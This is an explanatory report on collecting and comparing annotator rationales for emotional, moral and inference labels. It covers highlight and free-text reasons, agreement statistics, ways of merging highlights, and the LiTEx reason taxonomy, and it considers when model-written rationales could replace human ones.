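# Model-written explanations as annotation rationales: how reliable they are for emotional and moral text

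## Annotation rationales and why people collect them

Many language datasets begin with annotators, who label texts according to written instructions. The label might be an emotion such as "anger", a moral verdict such as "morally wrong", or a judgement about whether one sentence follows from another. Some projects also ask annotators for a rationale, the reason for the label. Researchers use rationales to check labels, train models and study why people disagree. Language models can now write a reason for almost any label for very little money, which raises the question of when a model's rationale can replace a person's.

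A rationale can show that annotators chose the same label for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) gave annotators the words of a speaker who gets "sick of winter" because everything looks dead. The annotators had to decide whether, given those words, "I'm so sick of summer" was true, false or possibly either. Two answered "false". One reasoned that the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive.

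In a table of labels these two people agree, but only the second has inferred a feeling that the speaker never mentions. They would probably disagree about a sentence such as "I love summer". (Another annotator answered "either", since the same person might also complain about summer's heat.) Jiang and colleagues found that annotators gave the same label for very different reasons in 16 of 122 items.

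### Three forms of rationale

The annotator may highlight the words that support the label, such as "the romance was enchanting" in a film review labelled "positive". Recent work on moral language also uses highlights. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, annotators marked the smallest segments that convey moral sentiment. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) follows the same procedure for moral categories such as betrayal and degradation. Highlights are convenient because software can compare them word by word, but they can only contain what is in the text.

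*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, gives an example where this matters. One sentence describes a race dog running on a track, and another describes the dog running around its yard. An annotator can highlight the track and the yard, but the reason the sentences conflict is a fact about the world, that people don't usually have race tracks in their yards. Stating that fact takes free text, the second form of rationale, which can express nearly any reason but is much harder to compare between annotators.

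Annotators can also pick a reason from a fixed list. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked annotators who had judged an action wrong to choose from ten moral principles, including harm, veracity and "promissory fidelity" (keeping one's word). Chosen categories are easy to count, but the list's designer decides in advance which reasons annotators can give. Wiegreffe and Marasović have no separate class for such lists. Their third class is "structured" explanations, which people write under constraints such as required inference rules.

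### From film reviews to benchmarks

The term "annotator rationales" goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which addressed the cost of labels. A classifier trained only on the label "negative" for a long review needs many examples to learn which of the review's several hundred words made it negative. Zaidan and colleagues therefore asked annotators to highlight the important passages as a hint.

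They turned each hint into a constraint on the classifier. From a positive review *x* they made a contrast document *v* by deleting one highlighted passage. The classifier assigns a weight to every word, and with *w* as the vector of these weights, Zaidan and colleagues required that

*w* · *x* − *w* · *v* ≥ *μ*

where *μ* is a margin that they tuned on held-out data. In words, the classifier should be less sure that the review is positive once the evidence is gone. (The method tolerates some violations, at a cost.) With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Three of the four annotators in the timing study needed roughly twice as long to give rationales along with labels, and the fourth more than four times as long. Zaidan and colleagues explain the modest overhead by the fact that an annotator must find some reasons anyway in order to choose a label.

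*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) is an early example of replacing human rationales with automatic ones. It reports that automatic highlights helped a sentiment classifier as much as human highlights did, a result its abstract describes as unexpected.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) then collected free-text rationales at scale for *e-SNLI*, in which crowdworkers explained the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For a pair in which one sentence has an adult holding a stick and the other has an adult walking away empty-handed, the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." They also showed that it is harder to produce a correct explanation than a correct label from telltale words alone. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair used such words to guess the right label for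 66 of 100 test items, but a similar model produced a correct explanation for only about 7.

However, the e-SNLI workers were explaining labels they had been given. Such an explanation records a reason someone could give for the label, which may not be the original annotator's reason. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues collected labels and explanations from the same people.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets with human highlights into one benchmark for models that extract their own rationales. It scored the models' highlights separately for overlap with what people had marked and for whether the model had relied on them. The second score used the contrast document from Zaidan and colleagues, a copy of the text without the words the model highlighted. It measured how far the model's confidence fell when those words were deleted.

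### Variation, error and implied meaning

Dataset builders have long treated differing labels as noise to be removed by majority vote. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that reflect plausible readings. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. The term does not cover errors, such as slips of attention.

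Labels alone rarely show whether an annotator made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to disagree, and rationales can help. Jiang and colleagues found six responses whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences, and all six had labels that differed from the others for the same item. In other cases, annotators gave legitimate reasons for unusual labels, even on items where five earlier annotators had all agreed.

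A split vote need not mean that anyone was unsure. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people to judge a sentence against a photo caption and later against the photo itself, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was still about 4.7 when the vote split three to two, compared with 5.4 when it was unanimous. They also compared 850 pairs of explanations and found 157 in which the label stayed the same but the reason changed. They chose all 850 pairs from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photo, so the rate may well differ elsewhere.

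*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that, for moral text, a model with a component for individual annotators could learn their differing patterns, which would be impossible if the differences were random. This is weaker evidence that the differences are defensible than it seems, because an annotator who consistently misunderstands an instruction is also predictable.

Emotional text is hard to annotate because much of its meaning is unstated. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) point out that a sentence may name an emotion, imply a character's state, provoke a feeling in the reader, or take its emotional weight from its place in the story. Annotation guidelines rarely specify which of these counts, so two careful annotators can answer different questions about the same sentence.

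Öhman and colleagues studied how three annotators labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, with up to three emotions per passage. The two most active annotators entered the same first emotion for 42% of passages but shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, perhaps because both words fit a hostile passage. One annotator's fear also tended to coincide with the other's anticipation, but neither often gave both labels to the same passage, so these look like competing readings of approaching danger. The third annotator labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages, so counting the blanks as "no emotion" would greatly overstate disagreement. A single agreement score does not separate these cases. Öhman and colleagues call their patterns "signatures" rather than causes, since labels alone do not establish why two people differed.

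A cue is the feature of a text or its context that signals a feeling or a moral judgement. In moral texts, it often lies in the relation between two facts. For example, someone promises to come, and later someone waits alone. Neither fact has to include a moral word that an annotator could highlight. An act can also be wrong on several grounds. A harmful deception, for instance, may also break a promise and show disrespect. Machidon and colleagues found that human annotators agreed on 88% of final verdicts, but the principles they selected had an average overlap of only 0.42 (where 1 means identical selections) for everyday cases and 0.265 for cases about duties and excuses.

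### Plausible, faithful and shallow rationales

A rationale is plausible if readers find it a convincing reason for the label, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from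 these tests can vary across tasks and models.

Researchers use "plausible" to describe two different things. Jacovi and Goldberg mean how convincing an explanation is. DeYoung and colleagues measure how much it overlaps with human highlights, as do Brandl and Eberle (2024) in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second by offering a persuasive reason that no annotator had in mind.

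Human rationales are not faithful by default either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on cognitive science research which found that people may lack access to the processes behind their own judgements, and that they can give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly altered its outcome. A human rationale is better treated as fallible testimony, though it is often the best evidence available.

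A rationale can also be plausible and nearly useless. Suppose the invented message "Thanks for remembering my birthday, only a week late" is labeled "anger", with the rationale "the writer is upset with a friend". That rationale is acceptable, but it would fit thousands of other messages. A better rationale would be that the thanks are ironic and the lateness is the grievance. Below, a "shallow" rationale means one that is acceptable but generic, either because it would fit many other texts or because it leaves out the detail that changes the reading.

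Several earlier definitions partly overlap with shallowness. Camburu and colleagues detected formulas such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) assesses in turn whether an explanation adds anything new, whether the new material is relevant to the answer, and whether there is enough of it. *REV* (2022) proposes a score for how much new information a rationale adds in support of its label, to penalise "vacuous" rationales. Shallowness is broader than vacuity, because a rationale can add something true and relevant and still miss the irony. It also differs from unfaithfulness, because a generic rationale may be faithful if the model chose "anger" on a general impression of annoyance.

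### Four uses and what a substitute must achieve

How good a model's rationale has to be depends on what the human one was for. If it was for training a classifier, model rationales are good enough when a classifier trained with them predicts human labels on new texts as well as one trained with human rationales, whether or not the rationales match anyone's thinking. The automatic highlights of 2010 passed a test of this kind for film-review sentiment. That result doesn't show whether such highlights would work for irony or broken promises, where the useful hint may not be in the words at all.

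Rationales can also help justify a label to someone who has to accept or reject it. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) describes a web tool that shows annotators a model's labels and explanations for posts about vaccination, which is meant to reduce their mental effort. For this use, a model-written explanation must help annotators accept correct labels and catch wrong ones. Being convincing isn't enough, since a convincing explanation for a wrong label makes the error harder to catch.

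A rationale can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights would misrepresent the model's reasoning every time. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of classroom talk, similarly found that the wording of real model rationales could be used to predict which labels were wrong. But if readers take a rationale as an account of how the model decided, as the judge would, it also has to be faithful.

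A model-written rationale must meet a much stricter standard when it serves as a record of how a particular person judged. It has to give that person's reason, not just a good reason for the same label. In the winter example, a model that wrote "the speaker probably loves summer" would be right about one annotator and wrong about the other, even though both labels were correct. A model can at most predict such a record, so its predictions need checking against reasons that the same people gave for the same texts.

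Researchers who want to know why people disagree need the full range of reasons, in roughly the proportions in which people hold them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even human data can easily lose this range. Annotators of hate speech highlight different words for the same label, and a majority vote over the words deletes those that only a minority marked. A model that writes one sensible rationale per label would lose the minority's reasons too. It would also have to explain how a single passage can support opposite labels. Zaidan and colleagues reported such a case in 2007, when one annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same sentence as a reason to call it negative.

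## Collecting human rationales and comparing highlighted words

Some of this variety disappears while a project is still collecting rationales. Researchers usually choose a form of rationale, write the instruction, and have several people independently annotate the same subset of texts. They then measure agreement, let the annotators discuss their differences, and measure again.

Each step involves decisions that affect the result, though published papers rarely discuss them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. Many of the ten had struggled with even the size of the unit. One team coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes switched from single sentences to longer exchanges because this raised agreement. A stereotype repeated within an exchange then counted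 only once, although the interviewee pointed out that repetition adds to its impact.

### Choosing the form and writing the instruction

Projects that want more than highlights can give annotators a fixed list of reasons or invite open comments. With a list, every annotator sees the same options, so an unticked reason is some evidence that it didn't matter to that annotator.

For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge AI-generated images, about 50 each. The annotators rated how harmful each image was and chose reasons from a list that included violence, sexual content and stereotyping. They could also leave comments, and the 5,372 they wrote often went beyond the list. One annotator objected to an image generated from the prompt "Signs of an early pregnancy" because it contained nudity and because it showed one ethnicity when the prompt had specified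 none. Another thought a distorted face showed pain, though the distortion was probably a rendering fault.

The instructions contained no moral language, and only 7.0% of the image prompts did, but 24.4% of the comments expressed a moral sentiment. These percentages come from a classifier based on GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues had tested on Reddit posts but not on comments about images. Comments about care, equality or purity were also associated with higher harm ratings, so the unrequested reasons were probably related to the judgements.

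However, the comments can't show how common each reason was. A third of the annotators left none, while 90 people left more than 20 each and so wrote at least 35% of the total. Someone who left no comment may have had the same moral objection as someone who did. Wang and colleagues recommend combining structured answers with room for open reasoning. A project that needs to measure how common each reason is could reasonably require a comment on every text in the shared subset and make comments optional elsewhere. Someone then has to sort the comments by reason, which has its own agreement problems.

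Instructions for highlighting have to specify how much text to mark, for example the smallest span that conveys the judgement. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, tested how much such wording matters. They had 332 people label ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlight their reasons, varying the instructions and the software. People highlighted similar amounts under six instructions, including one that asked for "ALL" relevant words and one that asked for 10–20% of the text. The typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words.

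The software made a bigger difference. When participants could no longer drag the mouse across a phrase and had to click each word, the typical share highlighted fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. Nine of 18 people marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen" when they could drag, but only three did when they couldn't. One change of wording did affect agreement among people who had to click. Those asked for "words" agreed more than those asked for "words and phrases", with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 instead of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

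Higher agreement of this kind can mean that the highlighted words capture less of the meaning. One reviewer joked that a film would be worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. A few participants in each group marked most of the sentence, but most participants in the group without dragging marked only "destroyed". That word alone doesn't convey that the film is bad, let alone that the reviewer is joking. For irony and broken promises, it would be better to ask for the smallest span from which another reader could work out the judgement, even if annotators then agree less about its boundaries.

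Sullivan and colleagues also asked some participants to mark words that pointed towards the opposite label. Many marked the same word for both labels, for example "not very interesting" as a reason for "negative" and "interesting" as a reason for "positive". In an ironic text, annotators could use this second set of highlights to mark the word "great". But highlighting for both labels took about 3.8 times as long as labelling alone, compared with about 2.5 times for ordinary highlighting.

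Sullivan and colleagues conclude that rationales need to be worth as much as 2.5 times more labelled data. Their comparison doesn't count any improvement in the labels themselves. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected over 10,000 judgements of how relevant web pages were to a search topic, and found that asking for rationales made the judgements more reliable.

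### Annotating a shared subset, before and after discussion

Three annotators per text, a common number, give only a rough picture of what a larger group would highlight. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word under each instruction, then correlated the counts between instructions. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18 people per instruction, but averaged between 0.56 and 0.65 with three people drawn at random from each group. Nearly everyone marked the same few words, but many other words were marked only by the occasional person, so a different three people would have produced noticeably different highlights.

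The person who highlights words to justify a label should also be the person who chose it. For *HateXplain*, the best-known dataset of highlighted hate speech, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. They tested 621 crowdworkers in a pilot and kept the 253 who classified posts accurately. Three of these labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority had called it hateful or offensive, two or three annotators then highlighted words to justify that label. The researchers tried to use the original annotators for this step but sometimes had to use others, so some of the rationales may explain someone else's label, as in e-SNLI.

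Researchers should measure agreement before any discussion because afterwards they can't tell how far people had agreed independently. One confident annotator may have persuaded the rest. Keeping the original highlights is also useful, since someone may have given up a defensible reading during the discussion.

The discussion is still useful for finding out why people differed. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. An annotator may have failed to follow the instructions (error), the instructions may not determine the answer (ambiguity), or the text may not contain enough information (impossibility). The answer may depend on personal values (subjectivity), or the task may have the wrong kind of annotator (identity), as when an AI system fills in for people whose preferences the researchers wanted to know. New instructions can fix ambiguity, but they won't help with an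 isolated message that could be sincere or sarcastic. Researchers should restore that message's context or drop it.

Rationales make these cases easier to tell apart. Riedler and colleagues describe an annotator who had to decide whether a scene was in Colorado. When given the caption, the annotator reasoned that it could be and chose "neutral", but when given the photo, the annotator reasoned that there was no evidence of Colorado and chose "contradiction". Both rationales express the same uncertainty, so the problem is the unclear boundary between the two labels, which a clearer definition might fix.

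For the second measurement, annotators should get texts they haven't discussed. Otherwise the new score partly reflects how well they remember the meeting. A project can also have people re-annotate some of the same texts later. If a person's highlights differ from their own a month earlier as much as they differ from a colleague's, the difference between the two people may be mostly noise. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such checks among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. There is no accepted interval between the two rounds.

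### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, both label an invented message as "anger" and highlight the parts of the text that led them to that label. The message is a sarcastic remark of ten tokens (words or punctuation marks) about someone who keeps promises only when it is easy.

| | Great | , | another | promise | he | kept | until | it | cost | him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
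| A | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| B | ✓ | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

*Jaccard overlap*, which papers on highlighting often call "intersection over union" or IoU, is the number of tokens that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Both annotators marked "until" and "cost", and together they marked seven different tokens, so *J* = 2/7 = 0.29.

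*Token F1* divides the shared tokens by the average number that each person marked:

*F*1 = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

A marked four tokens and B five, so *F*1 = 4/9 = 0.44. Each measure can be calculated from the other, since *F*1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*) for any pair of highlights, where *J* is the IoU. F1 is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial, so an F1 score in one paper and an IoU score in another are not directly comparable.

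Neither of them allows for chance. Two people who each highlight half of a text at random will share plenty of words. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of tokens on which the annotators made the same decision, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each marked tokens at random at their own rate. A and B agree on five of the ten tokens (both marked two and both left three unmarked), so *p*ₒ = 0.5. A marks 40% of tokens and B marks 50%. By chance, they would both mark a token 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, so *p*ₑ is also 0.5, and kappa is 0.

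*Krippendorff's alpha* uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For two annotators who mark or don't mark each token, *D*ₒ is the share of tokens on which they differ, again 0.5. *D*ₑ is how often two decisions drawn at random from the pool of all 20 (nine marks and eleven blanks) would differ. That is 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19) = 0.52, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.52, or about 0.04. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because it pools the two people's rates and corrects for the small sample. It also works with more than two annotators and with missing annotations, so it suits a dataset like HateXplain, where some posts have two sets of highlights and others three.

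The chance-corrected scores depend on how much unmarked text surrounds the highlights. Suppose the same sentence appeared in a post of 100 tokens and neither annotator marked anything else. Jaccard and F1 would stay the same, but kappa would rise from 0 to 0.42, because two people who mark so little are unlikely to mark the same words by chance. As the amount of unmarked text grows, kappa approaches the F1 score. Di Eugenio and Glass, in *The Kappa Statistic*, warned that researchers working with language data had largely neglected such effects. They discuss how kappa changes with the frequency of each category and with differences in how often annotators use it. A paper that reports kappa or alpha for highlights should also report the length of the texts and the share of words that people marked.

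A marked the promise and the point at which it failed, while B marked the sarcastic opening and the condition. On all of these measures, their agreement is poor or almost absent. Yet if asked to explain in words, both might answer that he broke his word as soon as keeping it required a sacrifice. Riedler and colleagues would count those explanations as matching, because they rest on the same underlying consideration, even if the annotators worded them differently. Overlap measures where annotators found their evidence, and only indirectly how they interpreted it, so annotators can also mark the same words for different reasons. For example, two annotators could both mark "until it cost him", one because it shows disloyalty to the speaker and the other because it shows greed.

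### Agreement in published datasets

In the film-review study, people nearly always agreed on the label (alpha was close to 1), but the alpha for their highlights was only around 0.3. The two alphas were closer in two hate speech datasets. Muscato and colleagues report 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain, and 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales in HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The average token overlap between annotators was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain.

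HateXplain's agreement scores don't show that its annotators agreed more about reasons than about labels, because the two scores measure different tasks. Annotators chose among three categories to label a whole post, but made a yes-or-no decision on each word to mark their rationale. Also, only posts that a majority found hateful or offensive have highlights. The Brazilian dataset has higher scores for both labels and rationales, but its annotators were experts and only had to decide whether a comment was offensive, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences raised agreement.

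Published figures also need checking against the original source. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 when describing how annotators labelled the posts, and compare it with datasets that have no highlights, so it appears to measure agreement on labels. *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites it as HateXplain's agreement on rationales. The same paper reports an alpha of 0.84 for highlights in film-review sentences, far above the 0.3 that Sullivan and colleagues found. But its two annotators were checking highlights that a language model had written, so they agreed wherever neither made a change. The two studies also used different reviews. A project that wants to know whether people independently find the same evidence should give them unmarked text.

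### Combining several people's highlights

Models usually train on a single set of highlights per text, so someone has to merge the annotators' versions. For example, one HateXplain post insults people who support immigration and refugees. Two annotators labeled it hateful and one labeled it offensive. All three highlighted "immigration" and "islamic", and two highlighted "illegal". Only the annotator who chose "offensive" highlighted "idiot".

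A *majority* vote keeps "immigration", "islamic" and "illegal" and drops "idiot". This removes careless marks, but here it also removes the insult that may have led one person to a different label. The *union* keeps every word that anyone marked, which is why *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses it. But the union grows with every annotator, and one person who highlights whole sentences can fill it with irrelevant words. *Graded* highlights score each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "immigration" gets 1, "illegal" gets 0.67 and "idiot" gets 0.33.

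With two annotators, "majority" has no clear meaning. If A and B were the only annotators of the sarcastic message, a rule that keeps words with more than half the votes would leave "until" and "cost", and a rule that keeps words with at least half would leave all seven marked words. Muscato and colleagues use a threshold of one half and give the number of annotators for HateBRXplain as two. (*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, which adds moral categories to the same comments, gives it as three.)

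Graded highlights also involve a choice of scale. Mathew and colleagues wanted the weights in each post to add up to 1, so that they could serve as a target for the model's attention, the weights it places on words as it processes a text. They computed the weight of word *i* from *m*ᵢ, the share of annotators who marked it:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*m*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*m*ⱼ/τ)

The "temperature" τ controls how sharply the weights favour marked words. In the sarcastic message, with τ = 1, a word that both people marked gets a weight of 0.16, and a word that neither marked gets 0.06. With τ = 0.2, the weights are 0.41 and 0.003. Mathew and colleagues chose τ by testing on held-out data, so the final weights depend partly on model performance and not just on how many people marked each word.

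Muscato and colleagues compared these ways of combining highlights on both hate-speech datasets. They used two training methods, and the table gives results for the one that came closer to the human highlights overall. In this method, the model learns to predict the label and is also trained to bring its attention closer to the human highlights. Token F1, defined above, here compares a model with people. The ranking score (the area under the precision–recall curve) measures how well the model ranks the words that people highlighted above the other words.

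| Highlights used in training | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: ranking | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Graded, best version | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded, other version | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Random words | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |

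Graded highlights did best on HateXplain, where annotators often differed, but majority highlights did best on HateBRXplain, where they agreed more. These scores are more mixed than Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that "softer" highlights, meaning graded ones and alternatives such as the union, generally lead to better results. A majority vote may lose little when people mostly mark the same words, which would explain the difference, but two datasets are not enough to establish this. Label accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.66 and 0.70 on HateXplain and around 0.90 on HateBRXplain.

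The two graded versions differ only in the formula that penalises the model for departing from the human data, yet the gap between them is much larger than the gap between majority and graded highlights. More troubling, training on random words gave nearly the same token F1 on HateXplain as training on majority highlights, and the highest score on a related measure based on IoU. Muscato and colleagues used a single fixed random seed, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The graded highlights came with graded labels (the share of annotators who chose each label), while the majority and union highlights came with a single label per post, so some of the benefit may be due to the labels.

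Given such results, a project should publish each annotator's highlights separately, because they can't be recovered from a merged set. Anyone who needs a majority, union or graded version can compute it from the individual highlights. It's unclear how far the comparison applies to newer systems. Muscato and colleagues tested only BERT-type models, which are relatively small and choose a label, with their attention weights serving as the rationale. A large language model that writes its reasons in sentences may respond quite differently to the same highlights.

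## Checking whether annotators give the same written reasons

If one annotator highlights "until it cost him" because it shows disloyalty and another because it shows greed, overlap measures can't detect the disagreement. Their written reasons would show the difference, but sentences are harder to compare than highlighted words. Automatic similarity scores depend heavily on wording, so researchers usually have people sort the reasons into categories and then compare the categories.

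### Building a codebook

It's best to build the codebook (the categories and the rules for applying them) from a sample of the reasons themselves. Jiang and colleagues instead started from a list of causes of disagreement that two linguists had compiled by studying the sentences. When one of the researchers applied this list to the annotators' explanations, the resulting codes agreed poorly with the linguists' coding of the same items (an alpha of 0.30).

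The explanations also revealed a cause that was not on the linguists' list. In 28 of 122 items, annotators were answering different questions about the same sentence. One sentence claimed that a commentator had a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, while others considered whether his stance was the reason for it.

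Each category needs a definition, a question to ask of every reason, some examples and a rule for borderline cases. Two coders then sort the same reasons independently, without seeing the label or who wrote the reason. A coder who sees the label "neutral" may expect a reason about missing information and read one in, making reasons and labels appear more closely linked than they are. A coder who recognises the writer may assume that person's usual reason. Coders also need the original text, because a reason such as "because of how he starts" can't be understood without it.

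Researchers should measure how often the coders agree before measuring how often the annotators agree, because coding mistakes look like differences between annotators. If a coder puts one reason in ten in the wrong category at random, then when two annotators give the same reason, both copies will be categorized correctly only about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). High agreement between coders shows only that the categories are usable, and the annotators may still rarely give the same reason.

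### The LiTEx taxonomy

*LiTEx* (2025) presents a detailed codebook for textual inference, the task in the winter example. The labels in this task are "entailment" (true), "contradiction" (false) and "neutral" (possibly either). Six of the codebook's eight categories cover reasons that rely on the text, and the other two cover reasons that rely on world knowledge.

| Category | What the reason relies on | Example |
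|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two phrases refer to the same thing | The person biking is the man in the first sentence |
| Syntactic | The same meaning in a different structure | The second sentence rephrases the first |
| Semantic | Related word meanings | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | Meaning beyond the literal words | Riding a bike means being on a bike |
| Absence of Mention | Something the text leaves out | Nothing is said about a lake |
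| Logical Structure Conflict | Claims that exclude each other | Three is not two |
| Factual Knowledge | A commonly known fact | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential Knowledge | Norms, customs or likely causes | A blue dress doesn't make a girl a flower girl |

Some boundaries between categories are subtle. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" counts as Semantic, but "a man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as Logical Structure Conflict.

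One coder applied the categories to explanations from e-SNLI, splitting those that contained several inferences, so 3,006 explanations became 3,108. To test reliability, two coders sorted a separate set of 201 explanations and reached a kappa of 0.86. They agreed most on Pragmatic, Absence of Mention and Logical Structure Conflict, and least on Factual Knowledge, which they tended to confuse with Inferential Knowledge. Coreference never came up in this test, so its reliability is unknown. The main coder saw each explanation's label while coding.

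The categories do capture differences that highlights miss. In one item, two people both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. For 61% of the 1,002 items, the explanations of a single label fell into more than one category. That figure probably overstates the variety, because misclassifying one of an item's three explanations is enough to create a second category.

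Models could also do the coding, though the early results are modest. GPT-4o, given the definitions and two examples per category, chose the same category as the human coder for 58% of explanations. A small BERT model trained on half of the coded data reached 70%. Always choosing the most common category would have matched the human coder for 31%. Newer models may well do better.

### Agreement in VariErr and LiveNLI

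Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied LiTEx to two datasets in which the same people wrote the labels and the reasons. LiveNLI is the dataset of Jiang and colleagues, with at least ten annotators for each item. VariErr has 500 items and the same four annotators throughout. (One passage in the paper calls VariErr's explanations model-generated, but people wrote them.)

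A second coder checked 100 explanations from each dataset, and agreement between the coders had a kappa of 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr. In the LiveNLI sample, one coder used Semantic 6 times and the other used it 16 times. Given their totals for each category, the coders could have agreed on at most 87 explanations, and the kappa implies that they agreed on about that many. Nearly all of their disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in how they used the categories, and a sharper definition of Semantic might remove much of it.

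To compare annotators, Hong and colleagues took four people from each dataset and grouped the items by how their labels split. They then calculated how often two annotators' reasons fell into the same category, and used a language model to measure how similar the reasons were in meaning (cosine similarity, shown here as a percentage).

| Split of four labels | VariErr: items | VariErr: same category | VariErr: text similarity | LiveNLI: items | LiveNLI: same category | LiveNLI: text similarity |
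|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 44% | 0.76 | 52.9 | 22% | 0.62 | 58.1 |
| Three to one | 29% | 0.60 | 52.8 | 35% | 0.56 | 54.5 |
| Two to two | 23% | 0.56 | 49.2 | 23% | 0.60 | 55.3 |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 0.50 | 48.2 | 20% | 0.54 | 53.6 |

Even when all four LiveNLI annotators chose the same label, 38% of annotator pairs gave different kinds of reasons. When the labels split three ways, more than half of the pairs still gave the same kind. These figures aren't corrected for chance, but chance can't explain this much agreement. Given how often each person used each category, random matching would produce agreement of about 0.23 in VariErr and 0.18 in LiveNLI.

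Hong and colleagues tentatively suggest that text similarity follows shared categories more closely than shared labels. The evidence is weak. In LiveNLI, it is mainly that two-to-two items score slightly higher than three-to-one items on both measures, and the similarity scores barely vary.

They also found that annotators whose reasons fell into the same category usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often gave reasons from different categories. The categories themselves may partly explain this. A reason about missing information naturally leads to "neutral", but annotators can choose "neutral" for several kinds of reason. If the coder saw the labels, as in the original LiTEx coding, that would further strengthen the link between category and label.

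A shared category is also weaker evidence than a shared reason. One annotator may doubt that the commentator's following is large and another may doubt that air strikes explain it, but both explanations could be categorized as pointing to missing information. Explanations that give the same reason can also be put in different categories. One LiveNLI item gives a man's phone number and then a version with a different area code. An annotator's explanation that the two numbers don't match was categorized as Logical Conflict, while another's that he can be reached at a different number was categorized as Semantic, though the reason is surely the same.

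Annotators also have habits in the kinds of reasons they give. One LiveNLI annotator relied on Inferential Knowledge in 54% of explanations, while the other three did so in 16% to 26%. That annotator could be reading the text differently or just writing explanations differently, and the categories can't distinguish the two.

### Four combinations of label and reason

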